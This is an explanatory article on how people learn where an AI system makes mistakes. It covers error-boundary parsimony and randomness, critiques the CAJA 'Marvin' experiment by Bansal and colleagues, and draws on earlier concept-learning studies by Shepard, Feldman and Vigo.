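# Simple, complex and random AI errors: how easily people learn where an AI fails

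## What is an AI's error boundary, and what makes one simple or random?

An AI's error boundary separates the inputs it answers correctly from those it answers wrongly. The idea comes from research on decisions in which an AI recommends an answer and a person accepts or overrides it. Doctors, judges and lenders already use such software. The quality of the final decisions depends both on how often the AI is right and on whether the person can tell which answers to reject. Some patterns of error make those answers much easier to recognize than others.

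Suppose a hospital can choose between two programs that predict whether a discharged patient will soon be readmitted. Each is right for 80 patients in 100. The first is wrong about every patient over eighty, a fifth of the total, and right about everyone else. The second makes mistakes on patients of every age and condition, and nothing on the chart shows which patients it gets wrong. A doctor who notices that the first program fails for patients over eighty can review those 20 patients herself and, if her own judgement is sound, correct every error. If she reviews 20 patients with the second program, she will catch four of its 20 errors on average, however she chooses the patients. To catch them all, she would have to review all 100 patients, so the program would save her no work.

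Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, supplied much of the vocabulary for this problem. They describe an AI-advised decision as a repeating cycle:

1. The environment supplies an input, x, such as a patient's record.
2. The AI recommends an action, h(x), such as enrolling the patient in a costly follow-up programme.
3. The person accepts or overrides the recommendation.
4. The environment returns a reward, which depends on the person's decision, on the action that would have been best, and on costs such as time.

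The team's performance is the sum of its rewards over many rounds. The person also learns in step 4, because the reward shows whether trusting the AI was a good idea. In hospitals, this feedback is slower and less clear. When an AI predicts readmission within 30 days, the outcome is known only weeks later, and an effective follow-up programme will prevent the readmission that would have confirmed the prediction.

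### The boundary and the user's picture of it

The error boundary is a function f that takes an input and the AI's answer to it, and returns true if the answer is correct and false if it is wrong. It is easy to confuse with the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different answers. For example, a crude program might predict that every patient over seventy will return to hospital and that nobody else will. Its decision boundary is a single age. But it is wrong about every patient over seventy who stays well and every younger patient who comes back, and describing that group would require knowing nearly everything about who falls ill again. Conversely, a huge neural network that nobody understands might fail on just one kind of scan. So a simple AI need not have simple errors, and a user can learn when a system fails without learning how it works.

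The user's mental model, m, is her belief about where the AI is right. Bansal and colleagues define it as a function from x′, the features she can see, to true (trust the AI here) or false (don't). They allow versions in which m outputs a probability or also takes the AI's answer and confidence as inputs. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, still take a mental model to be a person's understanding of a system's strengths, weaknesses and error boundaries. They point out that earlier work mostly dealt with classification and regression, where the boundaries are simpler. A translation, like much of what language models write, can be flawed in several ways and still serve its purpose, whereas a label is either right or wrong.

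Where the mental model departs from the true boundary, the person either accepts a wrong answer or overrides a right one. If a program fails for both men and women over eighty, a doctor who distrusts it only for the men will accept wrong answers, while one who distrusts it for everyone over seventy will override right ones. Older research on automation calls similar mistakes misuse and disuse. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake, rejecting automated controllers and losing their benefits. Lee and See also distinguish how well a person's trust matches a system's capability from how specific that trust is to particular functions and situations. A doctor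 who knows only that a program is right 80% of the time may trust it to the right degree on average and still not know which patients it is likely to get wrong.

### Parsimony and dimensionality

Parsimony is how simply one can describe the error boundary. On a graph, a straight line is more parsimonious than a wiggly one. For rules in words, Bansal and colleagues count conditions. A literal is one condition, such as "age = old". A conjunction is a group of literals that must all hold together, and a rule may join several conjunctions with "or". Their example is a program that gives wrong advice for older patients with high blood pressure and for younger patients with low blood pressure:

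(age = old AND blood pressure = high) OR (age = young AND blood pressure = low)

This rule has two conjunctions with two literals each. A program that errs only for young patients with low blood pressure has one conjunction with two literals, and so a more parsimonious boundary. (In examples like these f stands for the rule that picks out the errors, although the formal definition has f return true for correct answers. The error-picking sense is the one that matters for the probabilities of error.)

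An extra conjunction makes the error boundary more complex by adding another kind of case the AI fails on. An extra literal inside a conjunction also adds complexity, but the longer rule covers fewer cases, since there are fewer old patients with high blood pressure than old patients overall. Unless the experimenter holds the error rate fixed, comparing short rules with long ones can therefore mean comparing frequent errors with rare ones.

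The number of literals also depends on the terms used to state the rule. If age can only be old or young and blood pressure can only be high or low, the four-literal rule holds exactly when blood pressure is what one would expect for the patient's age. A doctor who already thinks in those terms needs only one condition. Bansal and colleagues chose the and/or format because it let them vary complexity in controlled steps, and they acknowledge that a real error boundary may take any mathematical form.

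Task dimensionality is the number of features of each input that the user can see. Adding features does not change the true rule, but it gives the user more false rules to eliminate. With three two-valued features, there are 12 possible rules made of one conjunction of two literals, and with ten there are 180. If a rule can join two such conjunctions, there are 66 combinations with three features and 16,110 with ten.

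### Stochasticity

All of this assumes that the AI fails every time the rule holds and never otherwise. Stochasticity is the degree to which that assumption is false, and two probabilities describe it. P(err|f) is the chance of an error where the rule holds, and P(err|not f) is the chance where it does not. For a clean boundary, P(err|f) is 1 and P(err|not f) is 0. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a program errs for 90% of young patients with low blood pressure and for nobody else, so P(err|f) is 0.9 and P(err|not f) is still 0. Errors are called one-sided when P(err|not f) is zero, as in this example, and two-sided when it is above zero.

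Accuracy alone does not show any of this, because very different combinations of the two probabilities can produce the same overall error rate. That rate is their average, weighted by how many cases the rule covers. Each of the four programs in the table is wrong for 20 patients in 100. The last two columns give the result for a doctor who knows the rule and overrides the program whenever the rule holds.

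| Errors | Patients the rule covers | P(err) where the rule holds | P(err) elsewhere | Errors she misses | Right answers she overrides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean rule | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-sided | 25 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Two-sided | 20 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 8 | 8 |
| Unrelated to the rule | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16 | 16 |

A user who knows the rule can catch every error if the errors are one-sided, though she will review some cases needlessly. If they are two-sided, she can still miss some even when she knows the rule perfectly. In the automation studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant one, and operators could regain trust in a system with a systematic fault once they had a way to work around it.

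Real classifiers can be far from the clean case, where a simple rule separates errors from correct answers. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) includes a failure rule for one group of images, based on a threshold for a single feature inside the network. The error rate was about 32% for images that met the condition, some 11 points above the group's average, and these images accounted for 46% of the group's failures. These figures imply that the rule covers roughly 30% of the images and that the classifier also fails on about 16% of the rest. A user who overrode the classifier whenever the rule held would reject a correct answer about two times in three and still miss more than half of the errors.

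### Where the randomness comes from

Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why errors may look random. One is generalisation. A learning algorithm that fitted its decision boundary to every training example would partly memorise noise, so developers often prefer a simpler model and accept some mistakes near the boundary. Users may have no simple way to tell those cases from similar ones that the model gets right.

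Sometimes the outcome itself is hard to predict. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 160 teams used rich data from a long-running study of families to predict six life outcomes, and the best models did only slightly better than a simple benchmark. For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) then interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. Lundberg gave Nautilus the example of a parent's death, which can't be predicted from a factor like income. An AI that advises on such outcomes will make some errors that nobody could have identified in advance.

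The remaining reason is representation mismatch, meaning that the user and the AI work from different features. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the basic differences between human and machine decisions. For example, a doctor who sees a patient or a judge who deals with a defendant forms impressions that are hard to put into a database. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) uses the word "unobservables" for features that affect the outcome but are missing from the AI's input.

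This kind of mismatch can help the user. Suppose the hospital's records do not show which patients skip their medication, and the program fails on many of those patients. The failures look random to a developer who has only the records, but a doctor who knows which of her patients skip their medication can predict them.

A simple error boundary can look random to a user who lacks information that the AI has. Suppose an AI judges objects of different sizes, colours and shapes, and fails only on small red circles, and on all of them. Its error boundary is one conjunction of three literals, with no randomness. For a user who cannot see colour, the best available rule is "small and circle". If half of the small circles are red, the AI fails on half of them, so P(err|f) for her rule is 0.5. Her rule is shorter than the true one but much less reliable. Its reliability also depends on the mix of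 cases, and P(err|f) falls to 0.1 if only a tenth of the small circles are red. If the AI instead failed on everything red, and red were equally common among all sizes and shapes, no rule she could state would predict its errors better than chance. She would be in the same position as the doctor whose program fails anywhere, even though the AI's errors follow a rule with a single literal.

The experimental game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) has a gap of this kind, since the AI has access to all of an object's features and the player to only some. Medicine may have a similar gap. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that models could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays with scores of 0.91 to 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Human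 experts generally cannot do this. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) warned that if a model misclassified all Black patients, radiologists working from the images alone would not be able to tell. They had not found a model that did this. The errors of such a model would follow a very simple rule but seem random to the radiologist.

So parsimony and stochasticity both depend on what the user can see, as well as on the AI. Machine learning has a parallel in the distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two classes that overlap when described by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added, and they conclude that the distinction is relative to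 the setting. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which no amount of the usual data reduces the uncertainty, but one observation from a different source removes it. The user who cannot see colour is in a similar situation. If she saw a thousand more small circles, she would only learn more exactly that the AI fails on half of them. Showing her the colour would make the errors predictable, but it would also give her one more feature to search through.

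## How can an experiment isolate the learning of an AI's errors?

When a doctor correctly overrides a program's advice, she may have known that the program fails on patients like this one, or she may have known more about the illness. Her decision would look the same either way, but only the first is knowledge of the error boundary. Researchers who study a real hospital also have little control over which mistakes the program makes. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021), a thesis that describes the 2019 experiments in more detail, gives both problems as reasons for using an artificial task. The task is a web game called CAJA, in which the only thing players have to learn is where an AI goes wrong.

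### The game

The player works on an imaginary assembly line with an AI named Marvin. In each round a box-like object appears, such as a small blue square, and Marvin labels it "defective" or "not defective". The player accepts the label or presses Compute, which always gives the correct label. The game then gives feedback and adds the payment for the round to her score.

A typical game has 100 objects. Experimenters can change the length of Marvin's error rule, the number of visible features and the randomness of the errors, or replace Marvin with an updated version halfway through.

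The correct labels are random. Whether a small blue square is defective has nothing to do with its size, colour or shape, so nobody can become good at spotting defective objects, however long they play. Marvin's mistakes do follow a rule. It might be wrong about every small circle, for example, and right about everything else. (Marvin can't be a trained model, since no model could learn random labels. The game makes its answers right or wrong to fit the rule.)

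Players in the same condition get different versions of the rule. One has to learn that Marvin fails on blue squares, another that it fails on red circles. Both rules are a conjunction of two literals, but people may notice some features more readily than others. If every short rule were about colour and every long rule about size, a difference in scores might only show that colour is easier to notice. Bansal and colleagues therefore assign the versions at random, which spreads such effects across conditions, though not exactly evenly with 25 players in each.

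### Why only knowledge of the errors pays

A player earns 4 cents for accepting a right answer and loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. Compute pays nothing in either case. If p is the probability that Marvin is right about the object on the screen, accepting it earns, on average,

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents.

This is above zero only when p is above 0.8. So a player who wants to maximise her earnings should accept when she thinks Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right, and otherwise press Compute.

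In the standard game, Marvin is right 80% of the time overall, which is exactly the break-even threshold. Over 100 rounds, a player who always accepts can expect to gain 80 × 4 = 320 cents and lose 20 × 16 = 320 cents. A player who always presses Compute earns nothing, and a player who chooses by flipping a coin earns nothing on average. To expect a profit, a player has to accept Marvin's answers more often for some kinds of object than for others. A player who knew a clean rule from the start would earn the full $3.20.

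The game would be a much worse test if the penalties were smaller. If a wrong answer cost only 4 cents, a player who accepted everything would earn $2.40 out of a possible $3.20 without knowing where Marvin fails. A high score could then come simply from trusting Marvin a lot.

The experimenters tell players both the payoffs and Marvin's overall accuracy. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that researchers can call people's decisions poor only if they gave those people enough information to know what a good decision would be. CAJA largely meets that standard, but the same paper warns that people may not understand even sound incentives. Some players may also dislike losses more than the calculation assumes. A player who minds losing a cent twice as much as she enjoys gaining one would want Marvin to be about 89% likely to be right before she accepted.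 Her caution would cost her money while she was unsure of the rule, but not once she knew a clean rule, because she would then be certain about every object.

### Regret falls with practice

Bansal and colleagues track learning through regret, the gap between what a player earned in a round and what she would have earned had she known whether Marvin was right. Regret is 16 cents for accepting a wrong answer, 4 cents for overriding a right one, and zero otherwise. A player who ignores the objects averages 3.2 cents of regret a round, whether she always accepts (0.2 × 16) or always overrides Marvin by pressing Compute (0.8 × 4). If her average falls below that level and stays there, that suggests she has learned something about where Marvin fails.

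Bansal and colleagues found that average regret fell over the rounds. Early in the game, it was especially high in rounds where Marvin was wrong, because players had not yet learned to override those answers. According to the thesis, regret converged to zero for most players.

The log of one player, whose Marvin failed on small circles, shows uneven learning. She accepted a wrong answer about a small red circle and soon began to override Marvin on small red circles, then on red circles in general. She accepted several wrong answers about small blue circles before she overrode those too. After one more mistake, on a small red circle, she chose correctly for the rest of the game. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45. Bansal and colleagues call a belief like "small red circles" over-fitted, because it misses some of the errors, and one like "all small shapes" over-generalised, because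 it includes cases Marvin gets right. Each case that an over-fitted belief misses costs the player 16 cents, while each needless override costs 4.

This player improved in jumps. The average of many such logs would slope down smoothly even if nobody learned smoothly, so it is a poor guide to how any one person learns. The log records only her clicks, so the researchers had to infer her beliefs. But in a longer, 150-round version of the game, they sorted players by whether their mental model was correct, partly correct, unsure or wrong. Bansal reports that players with better mental models scored higher, and that those who were unsure or wrong scored lowest. This makes it more plausible that scores reflect what players know about Marvin.

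People learned all of this with feedback in every round, which may be essential. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for right or wrong answers. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a helpful record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with an unhelpful record 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful one persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so people did not learn to trust the helpful one more. The experiment varied how often the chatbot was right, which should be easier to learn than where it is wrong. CAJA therefore tests what people can learn under good conditions, and its results may not carry over to work where people find out the correct answer late or never.

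### The missing quarter

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. The workers earned $20 an hour on average. To remove workers who clicked without trying, the researchers discarded everyone whose performance was in the bottom quarter, which leaves about 19 workers per condition.

Excluding workers with low scores is a problem because performance is also what the experiment measures. A low score may come from a worker who didn't try or from one who tried and failed to learn, and the cut removes both. The worker who tried can even score lower and be removed first. A worker who presses Compute 100 times without looking scores zero, while one who firmly believes that Marvin fails on red squares, when it really fails on blue circles, would lose 80 cents in a game with 20 red squares and 20 blue circles.

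Suppose that 19 of 25 honest players learn the rule perfectly and the other six never do. Over the last 50 rounds, the period for which the thesis reports most scores, the learners earn $1.60 each and the rest earn about nothing. The true average is $1.22, but removing the six lowest scorers raises it to $1.60 and makes it look as if everyone can learn the rule. If scores follow a bell curve, dropping the lowest quarter raises the average by about 0.4 standard deviations. It also shrinks the standard deviation by about a quarter, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

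The cut can't have produced the whole effect, though. If every player had flipped a coin, removing the unluckiest quarter would leave an average of about 17 cents over the last 50 rounds. The averages that Bansal plots for rules with one conjunction lie roughly between 50 cents and $1.50. Many people therefore did learn where Marvin fails, but the experiment doesn't reliably show what share of people can.

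Dropping low scorers can also bias comparisons between conditions. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn against dropping participants because of anything the treatment could have affected. A harder rule lowers scores, so it also changes who falls in the bottom quarter. The table shows two invented cases where researchers drop the six lowest scorers from each group of 25.

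| Players who learn the easy rule | Players who learn the hard rule | True difference | Difference after the cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 of 25 | 19 of 25 | 24 points | 0 points |
| 19 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 24 points | 32 points |

The cut hides a real difference in the first case and exaggerates one in the second. If the researchers instead ranked all the players together, the cut would remove more people from the harder conditions than from the easier ones, which would tend to hide differences.

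Researchers can screen for effort without looking at the scores. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends attention checks, such as very easy questions that anyone reading them will get right. Jones and colleagues excluded 17 of 140 students (12%), most of them for failing such a check. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 6.5% of participants failed. If spam was about as common among the CAJA workers, at least half of those Bansal and colleagues removed were playing honestly. This is only a rough guide, because both later studies recruited from other pools of people.

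### What the game leaves out

Random labels remove human expertise, so people can't catch an AI's mistakes in the usual way, by noticing that an answer looks wrong. In real work, people learn about the task and the AI at the same time. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices were trained to diagnose cancer with or without an AI's help. Those who had help were later better calibrated when they worked alone, and better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. It is hard to tell how much of the second gain came from knowledge of the AI and how much from knowledge of cancer. CAJA avoids that question, but it can't show how the two kinds of knowledge combine. In Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), the developers said the platform was in an early phase and that they planned to add users with varying expertise.

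Compute is also an unusually good alternative. It is never wrong, and its only cost is the 4 cents that the player could have earned by accepting a right answer. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, analyse a more general case, in which a person who solves the task herself is right with probability a. A correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the task costs an extra λ in time or effort. She should accept the AI's answer if its probability of being right is at least

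a − λ / (1 + β).

CAJA corresponds to a = 1, λ = 1 and β = 4, which again gives a threshold of 0.8. If the person is right only 90% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.7, because relying on her own answer is now less attractive. So two doctors with identical beliefs about a program could rightly make different choices if one were better at diagnosis or had more time. An observer who saw only their decisions might conclude that one of them understood the program better.

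The game also shows players a few properties, so they have to work out which ones matter but don't have to think of them themselves. A radiologist looking at a scan has no such list, and the errors may go with a feature she would never think to check. Anthis and colleagues suggest a test closer to the radiologist's situation, with errors that depend on an inconspicuous detail such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels.

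Finally, players can only accept or reject Marvin's answer. In much of psychology's work on advice, a person first forms her own estimate and then moves it part of the way towards the adviser's. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) uses this approach to measure how far people update their beliefs in response to AI recommendations. CAJA can't use it, because a player has no opinion of her own about a random label. If she had one, she could also use it to judge the adviser. Jones and colleagues cite experiments in which people adjusted to an adviser's quality without any feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own.

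A yes-or-no choice also reveals little about how sure a player is. Someone who accepts Marvin's answer may think it 81% or 99% likely to be right. Anthis and colleagues measured confidence more finely. They showed people an AI's successes and failures, then asked how much they would pay to use it for a chance at a 50-cent reward. A person who bids 25 cents presumably believes the AI has at least an even chance of success. Collecting such bids for different kinds of task could reveal a partly formed idea of where an AI fails. CAJA would not detect that idea until it was strong enough to change a player's choice.

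## Are simple error rules easier to learn than complex ones?

Bansal and colleagues used the Marvin game to compare error rules of different lengths. Players scored higher when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Their scores also generally fell as the game showed more features of each object. Both results suggest that people learn simple error rules more easily. But when Marvin failed on only one kind of object, players scored higher the more conditions defined that kind. For example, they did better if Marvin failed only on small red squares than if it failed on all red squares.

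These scores are hard to interpret because they depend on how often Marvin is wrong as well as on what players have learned. Older experiments on how people learn categories avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that complexity makes a rule harder to learn.

### The error rate changes the score

Suppose each feature has two values and all combinations are equally common, so a quarter of the objects are red squares. If Marvin fails only on those, a player who knows the rule accepts its answer for the other three quarters, earns 4 cents for each, and averages 3 cents a round. If Marvin also fails on small circles, it is wrong about half of the objects, and a player who knows this longer rule averages only 2 cents. Her score is a third lower, although she knows the rule perfectly in both cases.

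The table shows the same calculation for other rules. The last column is for a player who ignores the objects and either always accepts or always presses Compute, whichever pays more.

| Marvin fails on | Share of objects | Cents per round, rule known | Cents per round, objects ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red objects | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red squares | 1/4 | 3 | 0 |
| Small red squares | 1/8 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
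| Red squares and small circles | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |

Frequent errors also make partial knowledge less valuable. Suppose a player has learned that Marvin fails on red squares but not that it also fails on small circles. Marvin is right on two-thirds of the objects that aren't red squares, and accepting its answers only breaks even at 80%. If she accepts them, she loses 2 cents a round on average. She would do better to press Compute every time, so knowing half of the rule earns her nothing. If red squares and small circles each made up only a tenth of the objects, the same knowledge would earn her 1.6 cents a round, half of the maximum.

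So it matters whether Bansal and colleagues held Marvin's accuracy constant. Their platform lets experimenters set the accuracy, and they conclude that systems with "exactly the same accuracy" can lead to different team performance. They can't have used the even mix of objects assumed above in every game, because with a clean two-literal rule that mix makes Marvin right 75% of the time, not the 80% of the standard game. They must have made some objects rarer or used features with more than two values, and they could have kept Marvin at 80% for the longer rules in the same way.

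But they don't report the accuracy in each condition, and some of what they write suggests that it varied. They say scores were higher for longer conjunctions because the errors become "more specific", which makes most sense if longer rules meant fewer errors. In the separate experiment on updates in their workshop paper, Bansal and colleagues raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% when they went from two literals to three. They changed both on purpose, because they wanted to know what happens when an AI improves. If accuracy also varied in the comparison of one conjunction with two, the error rate could explain some or all of the difference in scores.

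Of the three results, the one for literals is the weakest evidence about learning. With the even mix, if Marvin fails only on small red squares, a player who learns nothing and always accepts would average 1.5 cents a round. That is half of what a perfect player earns when Marvin fails on all red squares. Holding Marvin's accuracy at 80% would create a different problem, because small red squares would have to appear in a fifth of all rounds. If players see only size, colour and shape, the small red square is always the same object, so a player could learn to recognise it without combining three conditions.

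The workshop paper reports the same finding in the opposite direction, saying that people form a mental model more easily when the rule has fewer literals. Both versions could be true, because a longer conjunction may be harder to learn but still produce higher scores if the rule matters less to the score.

A better measure of learning would be the share of Marvin's wrong answers that a player overrides, minus the share of its right answers that she overrides. Whatever the error rate, a player who knows a clean rule and acts on it scores 1, and one who ignores the objects scores 0 on average. The player who knows only about the red squares, and accepts everything else, scores 0.5 whether Marvin is wrong about 20% of objects or 50%, but she would gain 1.6 cents a round at 20% and lose 2 cents a round at 50%.

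Even this measure depends on the payoffs. If a player sensibly presses Compute every time because Marvin errs so often, she scores 0 and seems to know nothing. It would be safer to ask players at the end whether Marvin would be right about each kind of object. The error rate should also stay the same across conditions, because it determines how many mistakes players have to learn from.

The finding about visible features still holds, because adding features that play no part in the rule leaves Marvin's accuracy unchanged. Red squares, for example, are equally common whether or not the game also shows an object's size. Scores probably fall because players have more false rules to eliminate and can rely less on memory. With three two-valued features there are only eight different objects, and each appears about 12 times in 100 rounds, so a player could memorise how Marvin does on each. With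 ten features there are 1,024 objects and few would repeat, so players would have to find a rule.

### Six ways to divide eight objects

A 1961 study of categories by the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins held constant what may have varied in the Marvin game. They used eight objects, one for each combination of three two-valued features, and put four of them in a category. There are 70 ways to choose the four, but many differ only in which feature plays which role (all red objects or all squares, for example), so they reduce to six types. The table describes each type as if it were a rule for Marvin's errors. The last column gives a measure of complexity from later work.

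| Type | Marvin fails on | Feldman's complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | All red objects | 1 |
| II | Red squares and blue circles | 4 |
| III | Red squares and small circles | 6 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of the properties red, square and small | 6 |
| V | All red objects except the large red circle, plus the large blue circle | 6 |
| VI | Objects with exactly one, or all three, of the properties red, square and small | 10 |

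Bansal and colleagues use Type III as their example of a two-conjunction rule. An AI whose errors followed any of these rules would be wrong about exactly half of the objects, so the error rate can't explain why some rules are harder to learn than others. Shepard and colleagues counted the mistakes people made before they could classify the objects reliably. People made the fewest mistakes on Type I, more on Type II, still more on Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and the most on Type VI. So at a fixed error rate, people find "red" easier to learn than "red squares and small circles".

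The order also shows a weakness in counting conjunctions and literals. Types II and III both have two conjunctions of two literals each, yet Type II was easier in the 1961 results. Type II has the same form as the earlier example of a program that fails for old patients with high blood pressure and young patients with low blood pressure. A learner can ignore the third feature in Type II but needs all three features for Type III.

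Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed a measure that he believed explained the order. The Boolean complexity of a category is the number of literals in the shortest formula that describes its members using "and", "or" and "not". "Red and square, or red and circle" has four literals, but if every object is a square or a circle, it means the same as "red", so its complexity is 1. Feldman's idea is that people learn a category by finding a shorter description of it, so categories whose descriptions can't be shortened much are hard to learn.

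The player from the previous section whose Marvin failed on small circles seems to have shortened her rule in this way. Before she settled on that two-literal rule, she apparently treated small red circles and small blue circles as two separate facts, each a conjunction of three literals. Two such conjunctions are harder to remember than one short rule, which may explain her last mistake. Her early beliefs were more complex than the actual rule, so people may start with complex guesses even when the error boundary is simple.

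Feldman tested his measure on 41 types of category, far more than anyone had tried before. He showed people drawings of imaginary amoebas whose nuclei differed in features such as shape, size and shading. For 10 to 20 seconds they saw every possible amoeba at once, with the members of a "species" at the top of the screen and the rest at the bottom. Then they saw the amoebas one by one in random order and said whether each one belonged to the species. The 41 types cover every logically distinct category with three or four features and two to four members. He sorted them into six families, each with a fixed number of features and members, and between 20 and 57 people worked on each family.

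Accuracy fell as complexity rose. Within single families, complexity explained between 37% and 98% of the variation in average accuracy. Some families have only three types, so the high figures are weaker evidence than they seem. People also did better when Feldman applied the label to the smaller group of amoebas than when he applied it to the larger one. Across all the categories, complexity and this labelling effect together explained about half the variation.

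The labelling effect may matter for AI errors, because a user can describe the same boundary by the AI's errors or by its successes. "Marvin fails on red squares" and "Marvin is right about everything blue or round" divide the objects in the same way and are equally complex. If Feldman's result also holds for AI errors, people whose AI is usually right will learn the boundary better by thinking about its errors than about its successes.

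Feldman gave people more time to study larger categories and warned against comparing results across families, because their overall difficulty may differ. In a game with three two-valued features, comparing "red squares" with "red squares and small circles" would cross families, because the shorter rule covers two of the eight objects and the longer one covers four.

### Is complexity the right measure?

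Feldman did not always use the shortest formulas. Vigo, in *A note on the complexity of Boolean concepts* (2006), shortened them more systematically and found that some of the six types had lower values than Feldman reported. Type III, for example, can be written as "red and square, or small and circle", which has four literals, where Feldman counted six. By this count Types II and III are equally complex, and the measure no longer predicts that Type II is easier. Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, reports that nine of Feldman's 41 values were too high.

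This problem affects only the explanation, since people still found some of the categories much harder than others of the same size. Vigo instead measures what proportion of a category's members stay in it when one feature changes. For Type II, changing the size keeps all four objects in the category, while changing the colour or shape removes them all. For Type III, changing any one feature keeps half of the objects in the category. Vigo treats the three proportions as the coordinates of a point and takes its distance from zero, which is 1 for Type II and about 0.87 for Type III. A higher number means a more regular category, which should be easier to learn. This restores the order that Shepard and his colleagues found.

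That order depends on who is learning, what instructions they get and what they are looking at. Kurtz and others found in 2012 that Type II is no easier than Types III to V unless the instructions encourage people to form rules or attend to particular features. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) collects cases in which Type II is harder. Adults who classify colours by brightness, hue and saturation, which are difficult to tell apart, find Type IV the easiest after Type I, then III, V, II and VI. Four rhesus monkeys also found Type II harder than Types III to V. Children aged three, five and eight, who were tested only on Types I to IV, found Type II harder than Types III and IV.

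Pape and colleagues explain the two orders by how much doubt remains when a learner knows only some of an object's features. Take a learner who attends to two features at a time:

- If Marvin fails on red squares and blue circles (Type II), colour and shape together tell her everything, but any other pair leaves her with a fifty-fifty guess. Averaged over the three pairs, she has to guess two times in three.
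- If Marvin fails on objects with at least two of the properties red, square and small (Type IV), every pair of features settles half of the cases and leaves her guessing in the other half.

Type II is easier than Type IV only for learners who can pick out the most informative pair of features; for other learners, it is harder. Pape and colleagues show that the same formula predicts the familiar order, with Type II easier, if it uses the most informative features, and the reverse order if it uses the average over all features.

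The features in the Marvin game are easy to tell apart, so its players can probably find the best pair. A radiologist may not be able to if the features in a scan blend together. She might then find it easier to learn that a program fails on scans with most of several traits than to learn a compact rule about exactly two of them. None of this older work tested that with an AI's errors, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that the rule with the shortest formula is always the easiest to learn.

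### From categories to AI errors

The experiments on categories support a limited version of the 2019 claim. When two error rules cover the same number of cases, people will usually find the more complex one harder to learn, at least if the features are few and distinct. This also holds for rules that cover less than half of all objects. Feldman's families include categories with two, three or four members out of 16, or 12.5% to 25% of the objects, which is about as rare as the mistakes of an AI that is right 80% of the time.

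It is less clear how much complexity matters for any one user. Aitkin and Feldman (2006), in *Subjective Complexity of Categories Defined over Three-Valued Features*, tested 14 students on objects with three possible colours and three possible shapes, using a measure of complexity revised to allow features with more than two values. Accuracy again fell as complexity rose, but complexity explained only 6% of the variation for categories with three members and 11% for those with four. Feldman's earlier figure of about half is much higher, but it is for averages over many people, where differences between individuals largely cancel out, while the later figures are for individual students on individual categories. A developer could use complexity to predict which of several error patterns users will find harder on average, but it would be a poor guide to whether a particular doctor will learn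 a particular pattern.

The older experiments also count every mistake equally, while a user of an AI may do quite well with a belief that is only roughly right. Suppose again that Marvin fails on red squares and small circles and that all objects are equally common. A player with a simpler, over-general rule overrides everything red or small. She catches every error but needlessly overrides half of the right answers, which would count as misclassifying two of the eight objects in Feldman's test. She still earns 1 cent a round out of a possible 2, whereas a player who knows only one of the two conjunctions earns nothing. So a complex boundary does less harm if a simple rule covers all of the errors without rejecting too many right answers.

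The learning conditions differ too. Feldman's participants saw every example on one screen, already sorted, and knew that their only job was to learn the category. Someone who works with an AI sees one case at a time, has to make a decision about each, and may not suspect that the errors follow a rule. Shepard's participants and Marvin's players got feedback case by case, which is closer to real work, but the experimenters still chose the features for them. Little research has closed this gap. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI errors.

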